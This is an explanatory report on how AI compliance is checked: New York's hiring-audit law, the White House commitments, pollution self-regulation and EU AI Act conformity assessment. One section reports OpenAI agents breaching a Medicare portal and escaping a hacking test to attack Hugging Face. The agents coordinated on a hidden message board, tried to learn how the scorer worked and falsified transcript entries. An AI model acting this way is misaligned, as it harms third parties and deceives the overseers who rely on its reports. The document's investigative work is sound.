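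In the reports that employers did publish, only nine of 386 ratios fell below the usual threshold of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many and possibly most products on the market fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

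These numbers are small, since the 18 reports included only 13 different ones, and the auditors were speaking from memory. The researchers call their explanations speculation. But employers do have an incentive to withhold bad results. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing it, but doing so gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. An employer that hides the report risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. A discrimination case can cost far more. So even if every published report is accurate, the reports as a group could give a false picture of the software in use.

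Employers can also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The city allows this because ratios for very small groups are unreliable, which is a fair statistical reason. Employers omitted about 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### Two inspections of the same 32 audits

New York also offers a rare opportunity to estimate *s*, the probability that a check finds a fault, because two public bodies examined the same documents. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and identified one case of non-compliance. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's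 report, which appeared in December 2025 and covered the two years to June 2025.

If all 17 problems were real, the department caught about 6% of them. An employer certain to face a review would then have had an expected penalty of 0.06 × $547,500, or roughly $33,000 a year, even if the department always imposed the maximum fine. The Comptroller's staff called the problems "potential", so the department may have caught a larger share, but the expected penalty would still be far below the maximum unless that share were several times higher. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it or consult the city's technology office.

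The chance of a review, *p*, was low too. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports only two complaints in two years. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible because few applicants would know they had anything to complain about. Both inspections also began from audits that companies had posted, so they missed any employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt.

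The episode should worry supporters of outside checks as much as their opponents, because a public authority with no stake in the results missed nearly everything that a more careful reader found in the evidence. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

The city's own use of AI has drawn similar criticism. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on a separate state audit. The auditors objected that the city conducted risk assessments on a voluntary or consultative basis and relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. If an agency forgets a tool or doesn't think of it as AI, the resulting list won't show that anything is missing.

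### Promises to the White House

The largest check on AI developers' promises covers the commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments include letting outsiders search the companies' models for dangerous behaviour, reporting publicly on what the models can do, and protecting the models from theft.

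In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point on a question if its documents gave sufficient evidence that it had taken the action in question. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed and settled any disagreements.

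The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. No company met every commitment. Five of the six companies behind the White House accord of September 2026 were among the signatories, and their scores ranged from 50% (Nvidia) to 83% (OpenAI). The sixth, xAI, had not signed in 2023.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average can't be more than 20.8%.

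A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. The companies had promised to protect them, and hardly any had promised to publish how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing too much would help thieves, but reply that at least one company had given evidence on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more. That seems right, but it is a criticism of the companies' openness and doesn't show how good their security was. The whole study measures how far an outsider can confirm that companies kept their word, so they may have kept it more or less often than a score of 53% suggests.

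The true figure could be lower because the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-generated images and audio, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. The average was 84% among the eight companies that make them.

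The two researchers agreed on 76% of the scores before any discussion, which may be the most revealing result. Although they had the same documents and questions, they differed on the rest, largely because promises such as "empowering trust and safety teams" were so vague.

### How OpenAI reported two break-ins

In two cases in 2026, outsiders could compare a developer's account of an incident with other evidence. Both involved OpenAI, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal work. Two incidents at one company can't establish how the industry behaves, and OpenAI may look worse than others simply because it has disclosed more.

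Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the events in Australia, based on official emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after reviewing a vast number of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

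OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to tell the victim. It emailed an address for security tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

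Nobody has shown that the email was false. It described how the agent got in and which files it read, reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability five days later. This self-report did fairly well on accuracy and completeness, but it failed because it came late and went to an inbox that nobody was watching closely.

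It is also unlikely that anyone else would have reported the breach. Services Australia began investigating only after it read the email, and an annual auditor would probably not have found one bad run among billions at OpenAI. The first delay was an honest blind spot of the kind the formula leaves out, but the 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. California's 15-day limit for reporting an incident, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email, although the breach would probably not have met that law's narrow definition of an incident. Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies well here because the harm was over and only the company knew of it. A company in that position has little to fear from waiting unless the law treats a late report more harshly than a prompt one.

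The other break-in was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can hack software, when agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In a first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The account didn't give the number of agents or mention that they had been communicating with each other.

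OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at the company. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added three main things to the July account.

One was the scale. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

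METR also found a different motive: the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They had worked out early on how to produce the answers that the test asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers they had reached by cheating. The motive matters for prevention because a company can lock the answers away if agents only want those, but every test result is open to doubt if agents want to deceive whoever grades them.

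The investigators also looked for concealment and found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified entries to show a different command from the one they had run. METR describes these as small experiments that were easy to spot. But developers rely on such transcripts when they assess their own models, and an outsider reading a company's report would normally assume the transcripts are accurate.

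OpenAI's own account also changed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on the same day as METR's report, describes the message board at length and explains that many agents had the correct answer days earlier and were worried about the scorer. It isn't possible to say how much of this OpenAI would have worked out alone, because its investigation was still going on while METR was on site and drew partly on METR's findings.

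OpenAI admitted that the leaders who handled an incident in early July, when the agents overloaded a shared system, did not know what another of its teams had already seen. That team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders fixed the faults they knew about, the tests resumed, and the agents built a new message board within days. If those leaders had filed a safety report on 7 July, it could have been honest and still have missed the main danger. METR could not have uncovered this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective the company's safeguards were.

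METR discloses several limitations of its investigation. OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, which left out most of the earlier message boards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The model it relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the models made mistakes in their reading and may have presented the agents' behaviour too charitably. It also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted outsiders to have the same access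 and editorial independence as the US board that investigates transport accidents.

The way METR obtained its transcripts is a stronger argument for outside scrutiny than any single finding. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported that these were not enough, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR substantially revised its report as a result. With only the first batch, METR would have published a less accurate account, and readers would probably have trusted it because METR was independent.

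### Evidence from pollution control

The remaining evidence is about factories and applies to AI only by analogy. But it draws on years of data from many sites, and nobody yet has comparable data on AI developers.

Under the Responsible Care programme, American chemical companies undertook, through their trade association, to improve their environmental and safety practices. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the programme to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected membership to spread good habits, because companies tend to copy their peers and adopt group norms. Critics expected companies to benefit from the programme's good name without making the effort, as long as nobody punished them. King and Lenox's findings were closer to the critics' prediction. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even a powerful industry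 body's pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Lenox told a student newspaper that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's defence that the programme had since changed. The association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. This defence concedes part of the criticism, because the association was citing outside checks as the reason to trust its members. Experiments have separately tested whether hired verifiers tell the truth.

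Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, are more hopeful. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and asked when plants that committed to self-regulation improved their compliance. Plants followed through more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

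The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Members of Responsible Care answered to a trade association that had no real penalties, while the plants in Short and Toffel's sample answered to a government with inspectors and fines, whether or not they promised anything. Self-regulation appears to work better as an addition to inspection than as a replacement for it, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their finding about threats is harder to reconcile with the simple formula, in which a larger *F* always helps. A plant that volunteers under threat may only be trying to placate the regulator, and may be less sincere than one that volunteers freely. If the same is true of AI, a government that threatens developers into making safety promises will get worse promises than one that inspects them regularly.

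The analogy has weak points. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions in agreed units, but no equivalent instrument measures the risk that a language model will help to build a weapon, and even the bias of hiring software depends on the cut-off chosen. A plant also changes little from year to year, whereas a developer may replace its model several times in a year.

Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so an authority with few inspectors should send them to the worst past offenders and rely more on self-assessment elsewhere. For AI regulators, this result is the most useful in practice but, for now, the hardest to apply. Clean Air Act regulators could identify past offenders from old inspection files, but most AI regulators have hardly inspected anyone.

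## How does a company assess its own system under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts and toys. The company that develops a system or markets it under its own name is called the provider. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets a list of legal requirements, through a process called conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment alone, which the Act calls internal control, and declares on its sole responsibility that the system complies. Some systems, mainly biometric ones and AI in regulated products, may need a private reviewer called a notified body.

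The seller of job-applicant software does not have to do any of this yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules for hiring software and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. No company has had to complete the procedure yet, so the evidence about it comes from the wording of the law and trial runs.

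### Is the system high-risk?

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from border control to credit scoring. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the list. But a provider may decide that a listed system is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk of harm to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, part of an online edition of the act, gives four grounds for this exemption, and the provider needs only one. In hiring, they might work like this:

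- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as one recruiter's unusual harshness, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

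The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants does this, so its seller cannot honestly claim the exemption.

Other products are harder to classify. Suppose the seller removes the ranking, and the software only highlights the words in each CV that match the job advertisement. The seller might call this a preparatory task, but a recruiter who opens only the CVs with the most highlighting is still using the software to rank people. The act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions, the technical documentation and the advertising. A seller whose brochure promises "the ten best candidates" will struggle to claim that the software performs only a narrow procedural task,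 but describing the software more modestly would make that claim easier to defend.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under drafts of the act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and was unsure about the other 40%. The final wording differs from the drafts, so these figures may have changed. But if specialists were unsure about so many systems, a provider with a commercial reason to prefer one classification can often reach it in good faith. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft in June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

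### What an exempt provider must disclose

A provider that exempts its system must write down why before selling it, show this record to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the amendment, would have ended the registration duty. Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this change, as the law firm Cooley explains, and the final text keeps the duty in a simpler form.

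According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the entry for an exempt system still includes the names of the provider and the system, the system's intended purpose, whether it is on the market, and the ground for the exemption. The amendment deleted two items from the original list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the member states where it is available.

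EU legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the amendment's preamble, but the deletions weaken it for both purposes. A journalist who looks up a hiring tool will learn that its provider says it performs "a preparatory task", but not why. An official in Lisbon will not learn from the entry whether anyone sells the tool in Portugal but, unlike the journalist, can demand the full record.

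Even the shorter entry improves on New York's hiring law, under which an employer can decide that the law does not apply to it and leave no public record. But the EU requires this entry only from providers that accept that Annex III lists their system and then claim the exemption. A provider does not have to register if it concludes that its product was never on the list, perhaps because it considers the product a general search tool that some recruiters use.

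The Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* describes how a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale, can challenge an exemption. If the authority has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to make the system comply by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

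That motive is hard to prove against a company with a plausible written record. A seller in a doubtful case may therefore expect that, at worst, it will have to do later the work it should have done at the start. In the meantime, it can sell the software.

### The three checks of internal control

If the seller accepts that its ranking software is high-risk, it must follow a short procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* lists three steps. The seller verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the software meets the act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

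In these checks, the company compares its documents with the law and its practice with its documents. The checks don't include a new test of the software. Other parts of the act require testing, but whoever carries out the Annex VI checks can rely on reports from the people who built the system. The checker can also be one of those people, because Annex VI does not require a separate reviewer inside the company.

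The details are in other articles of the act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has published in a full marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The quality management system is a set of written procedures for running the company that cover, among other things, how staff collect data and report incidents, how often they test the software, who approves changes, and which managers are responsible for what. Smaller companies can scale these procedures to their size.

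The technical documentation describes the software itself. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's purpose and design, where the training data came from, how people can oversee the system, its known limits, and how the provider tested it. The test reports must be dated and signed by those responsible, so an investigator can find out who vouched for a result. The original act let small and medium-sized companies provide this information in a simplified form, and the amendment extended the option to "small mid-caps", which are just above them in size.

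The provider then compares this file with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 requires the provider to meet the requirements in the other articles, taking account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Article 10 covers the quality of the data, including possible bias, and Article 11 covers the documentation. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs. Article 13 requires clear instructions for the employer. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, which matters if recruiters read only the first ten names. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

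The act sets numerical thresholds for hardly any of these requirements. Suppose a company sells recruitment software that shortlists women at 0.67 times the rate of men. The company must look for such bias and take appropriate measures against it. It retrains the model, raises the ratio to 0.74, and judges the remaining risk acceptable. A competitor might refuse to sell anything below 0.8. Both could follow the procedure faithfully and sign the declaration of conformity, because the act does not set an acceptable ratio. The first company's product might still break discrimination law, but someone would have to bring a case.

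To calculate such a ratio for ethnic groups, the seller also needs data that EU law normally restricts. The amendment's new Article 4a lets providers use this data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The rule protects applicants' privacy, but a seller that doesn't want to know its ratio can also cite the rule as a reason not to calculate it.

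Once the seller is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and puts the CE mark on its product, in digital form if it delivers the software online. It then registers the software in a database. The entry for a high-risk system includes a copy of the declaration, a basic description of the data and logic the system uses, and usually the instructions for use. It does not include the technical documentation or the test reports. The instructions must state how accurate the software is, but they need to give its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which the seller also decides.

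A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the seller planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial, so for software that changes every few weeks, the need for a new assessment depends largely on what the seller wrote in the first one.

### A trial with an emotion-recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took a small system through a complete self-assessment. The system is part of an art installation, where it detects emotions in a viewer's face and a film changes in response. They rebuilt the system's model and assessed it with a catalogue, similar to a long questionnaire, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They examined two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, but didn't have time for others with a similar level of risk.

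The rebuilt model chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But technical testing showed that its confidence in its answers averaged only about 27%, barely more than if it had assigned all four emotions equal probability. The existing documentation gave no sign of this, so a reviewer who checked only the documentation, which is most of what Annex VI requires, would have missed it. The training images also had no record of people's age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have tested the original model for fairness.

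The team labelled the images, added more varied ones and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and the system passed on both dimensions. This is good evidence that self-assessment can improve a product, because the questionnaire helped the developers find and fix faults.

The pass itself is less convincing. A model that is 79% confident should be right about 79% of the time. If that figure is an average over all faces, the new model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten points. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 46%, below the 60% minimum that the assessment applied to the system as a whole. Autischer and colleagues disclose this shortfall but accept it because they could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They add that other uses would require a fix. Accepting the shortfall is reasonable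 for an art exhibit, but a company with sales to protect would have more reason than these academics to excuse a weak result.

They also stress that a pass does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard turns a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can follow. The European Commission requests the standards, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts its compliance has to show what is wrong. Providers may use other methods, but they must justify them in the technical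 documentation. Under the Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers.

By late October 2026, only EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, had this status. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The seller can now obtain a presumption that its procedures are in order, but not that its software is accurate or fair. A company with excellent procedures could still sell software with a ratio of 0.67.

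The other standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they promised the key standards by the end of 2026 and asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts.

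The standards are being written quickly, which makes it more important to know who is writing them. They will settle much of what the act leaves open, such as how to measure bias, and companies that will have to follow them are helping to draft them. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho urged the Commission to be more open about this work in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

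### Systems already on the market

The missing standards were a main reason for the delay to December 2027. EU legislators also cite the late appointment of national authorities and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Some hiring software may not comply even after that date.

The act exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a system qualifies if even a single unit is on the market by then. If the seller lawfully supplies its ranking software to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to any number of others without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but the act sets no final date for those intended for private employers.

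It makes sense not to recall products that were lawful when they reached the market, but the rule gives software sellers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, or to describe their updates as minor. A hiring model that its developer avoids improving for legal reasons is not obviously safer than one that has gone through an imperfect assessment.

### After the declaration

Once the software is on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about how the system performs in use, following a written plan. If employers pass that information on, this monitoring could reveal problems the original tests missed, such as recruiters reading only the top of the list. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

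The provider must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by hiring software could be reportable even though it injures nobody, which makes the definition much broader than California's. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and some other cases. The duty to report depends on a link between the system and the harm, and the provider is usually the first to judge whether there is one.

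The Act gives market surveillance authorities strong powers. They can demand a system's technical documentation and training data, and its source code if they need it and other ways of checking have failed. They can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and can act against one that meets every requirement but still endangers people. The declaration of conformity therefore does not prevent a later investigation. But authorities have to choose which products to investigate, and the public entry for a high-risk system will rarely give them a reason to choose it over another.

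The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises some systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment made the office solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold hiring software based on its own model, it would answer to the AI Office, whereas a small company that built the same product on OpenAI's model would generally answer to a national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff and appoint independent experts. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection the office has ordered.

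### How much a false assessment can cost

A provider that breaks its main duties under the act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendment extended this lower limit to small mid-caps.

The relief weakens deterrence considerably. In the earlier example of a seller that would save €2 million by hiding a fault, checking about one seller in six was enough because the fine was €15 million. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fine is now €4.5 million, so the authority would have to check more than half of such sellers. For a small company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is €1.5 million, which is too low to deter it however often the authority checks. An order to withdraw the product might deter it, because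 that would threaten all future sales.

A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined separately for that, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same relief for smaller companies. This is oddly low compared with the fine for the breach a lie might conceal. Suppose an authority asks the seller with a turnover of €50 million whether its tests revealed bias, and an honest answer would expose a breach that carries the maximum fine of €1.5 million. A lie would add at most €500,000 to that fine if the authority discovered it, and the seller would pay nothing if it didn't. If both fines are at their maximum, lying carries a lower expected fine than honesty whenever the chance of discovery is below 75%.

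Authorities can strengthen the incentive to answer truthfully, because the act requires them to consider a company's intentions and cooperation when they set a fine. If honesty halved the seller's fine to €750,000, lying would carry a lower expected fine only if the chance of discovery were below 37.5%. Authorities that want truthful answers should announce such reductions before they ask their questions.

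### Does the act ask too little or too much?

The legislators chose internal control for practical reasons, not because they thought companies were impartial. According to the act's preamble, professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but systems such as hiring software involve different kinds of risk. The act therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". In its original 2021 proposal, the Commission had argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and that internal checks could work if strong enforcement followed. These reasons will weaken as auditors gain experience.

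In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue that the act delegates critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress. The example of the 0.74 ratio supports them, because the seller decides how much bias is acceptable in a product it wants to sell, and the rejected applicants have no say. Their objection also applies to the legislators' argument. Internal checks were supposed to come with strong enforcement, but the amendment cites the late arrival of national authorities as a reason for delay.

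Many companies complain of the opposite problem. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, focusing on how start-ups and smaller firms were coping. They call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Without them, a company with a dozen employees has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and defend its answer in writing. The legislators accepted much of this complaint when they postponed the rules and simplified the paperwork.

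Both complaints can be right, because a company can spend a lot on documents that nobody outside it reads. The shortage of qualified reviewers justifies letting the seller run its own tests, but not keeping the results out of the public database. Once the seller had calculated the shortlisting ratios for men and women, publishing them would add little expense and would give employers, applicants and authorities a reason to ask about a ratio of 0.74.

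## When must a private reviewer assess a system under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act requires a notified body to review only two groups of high-risk systems. These are biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already need an outside check under older laws, such as most medical devices. As the act stands, the company that sells applicant-ranking software will never have to show it to a notified body. Article 43 sets out which procedure applies to which systems, and the table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

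| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Biometric system whose provider has not fully applied them, or cannot because they do not exist | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, migration or asylum authorities | As in the two rows above, but a public authority takes the notified body's place |
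| Any other use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit | The provider, through internal control |
| AI in a product such as a medical device or toy | Whoever the product's own law requires, with AI checks added |

"Biometric" here means systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, or recognise emotions. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, like the face unlock on a phone. The art installation that researchers put through a trial self-assessment counts as biometric because it detects emotions, so its developers would need a notified body if the high-risk rules applied today.

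Every biometric provider will need an outside review if nothing changes before the rules start in December 2027, because most of the harmonised standards are still missing. If the remaining standards arrive in time, any biometric provider can avoid the review by applying them in full.

The provider also decides whether it has applied a standard in full. If it wrongly believes that it has, it can choose internal control, and no private reviewer will see the mistake. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, but the EU version is somewhat safer because the declaration of conformity must name the standards the provider used, so an authority that opens the file knows what to check it against.

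For police, migration and asylum systems, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. It must be a data protection authority or an equally independent public body. It doesn't depend on providers for its income, which is an advantage over a private reviewer. But it must also check the same products once they are in use, and if it finds a serious fault then, it may have to admit that it missed it earlier.

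Police can also start using a system before anyone has finished assessing it. Article 46 lets an authority permit this for exceptional reasons, such as public security. In urgent cases, police may start without permission and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, police must stop using the system and discard its results.

Whether AI in a product needs outside review depends on the product. EU law already requires a notified body to review most medical software, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, and that review will have to cover the AI Act's requirements too. A toy manufacturer can avoid outside review by following harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option when it puts AI in the toy, as long as it also follows standards covering all the AI requirements.

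The amendment also reduced the number of products in this group. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery will get separate AI rules under its own law, due by 2 August 2028.

### How a notified body reviews a product

Annex VII sets out the review. Suppose a company wants to sell a system to football stadiums for comparing faces at the gates with photographs of banned supporters, in a country that allows this.

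The company picks a notified body and applies for approval of its quality management system and for a product certificate. With each application, it must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same one to another body, so it cannot seek two reviews at once and keep the more favorable result. It can try a second body after a refusal, but notified bodies must tell each other about the applications they refuse.

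The reviewers first check the company's procedures against Article 17, a check that a provider using internal control would do itself. They might ask who approved the training photographs, how staff handle complaints about false matches, and who may change the similarity level that triggers an alarm. The notified body must give reasons for its decision. If the company later wants to change an approved procedure, it must tell the body, which decides whether a reassessment is needed.

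Next, the reviewers examine the technical documentation. Suppose that, according to this documentation, the system wrongly matches one visitor in 10,000, or about four people in a crowd of 40,000. The company measured this rate with well-lit photographs, but the stadium holds most of its games in the evening. The reviewers can demand more evidence or tests. If the company's tests still don't satisfy them, they must run suitable tests themselves. Under internal control, nobody outside the company can reject a test as too easy before the product goes on sale.

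The reviewers also get full access to the data the company used for training and testing, as far as they need it. If few of the test photographs show older women, for instance, the reviewers may ask for a separate error rate for that group.

Access to the model itself is harder to obtain. The reviewers must first try every other reasonable way of checking the system, find these insufficient, and give reasons for their request. The company must then let them examine the trained model, including its relevant parameters, subject to trade secret law. These conditions protect companies from needless disclosure, but reviewers who suspect a fault in the model may spend much of their time showing that nothing else will reveal it.

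If the product meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. The company then signs its declaration of conformity and prints the body's identification number beside the CE mark. If the product fails because of its training data, the body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the product before applying again.

A certificate lasts up to four years for a system listed in Annex III and up to five for AI in a product, and the notified body can extend it after a reassessment. Four years is a long time for software, so surveillance during that period matters. The notified body must audit the company periodically to check whether it still follows its approved procedures. It may also visit the places where staff develop and test the system, and may test the system again. Annex VII does not specify how often these audits must happen, so a notified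 body could attract clients by auditing less often.

Second, the company must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or its purpose. The body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. A new matching model would probably need a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

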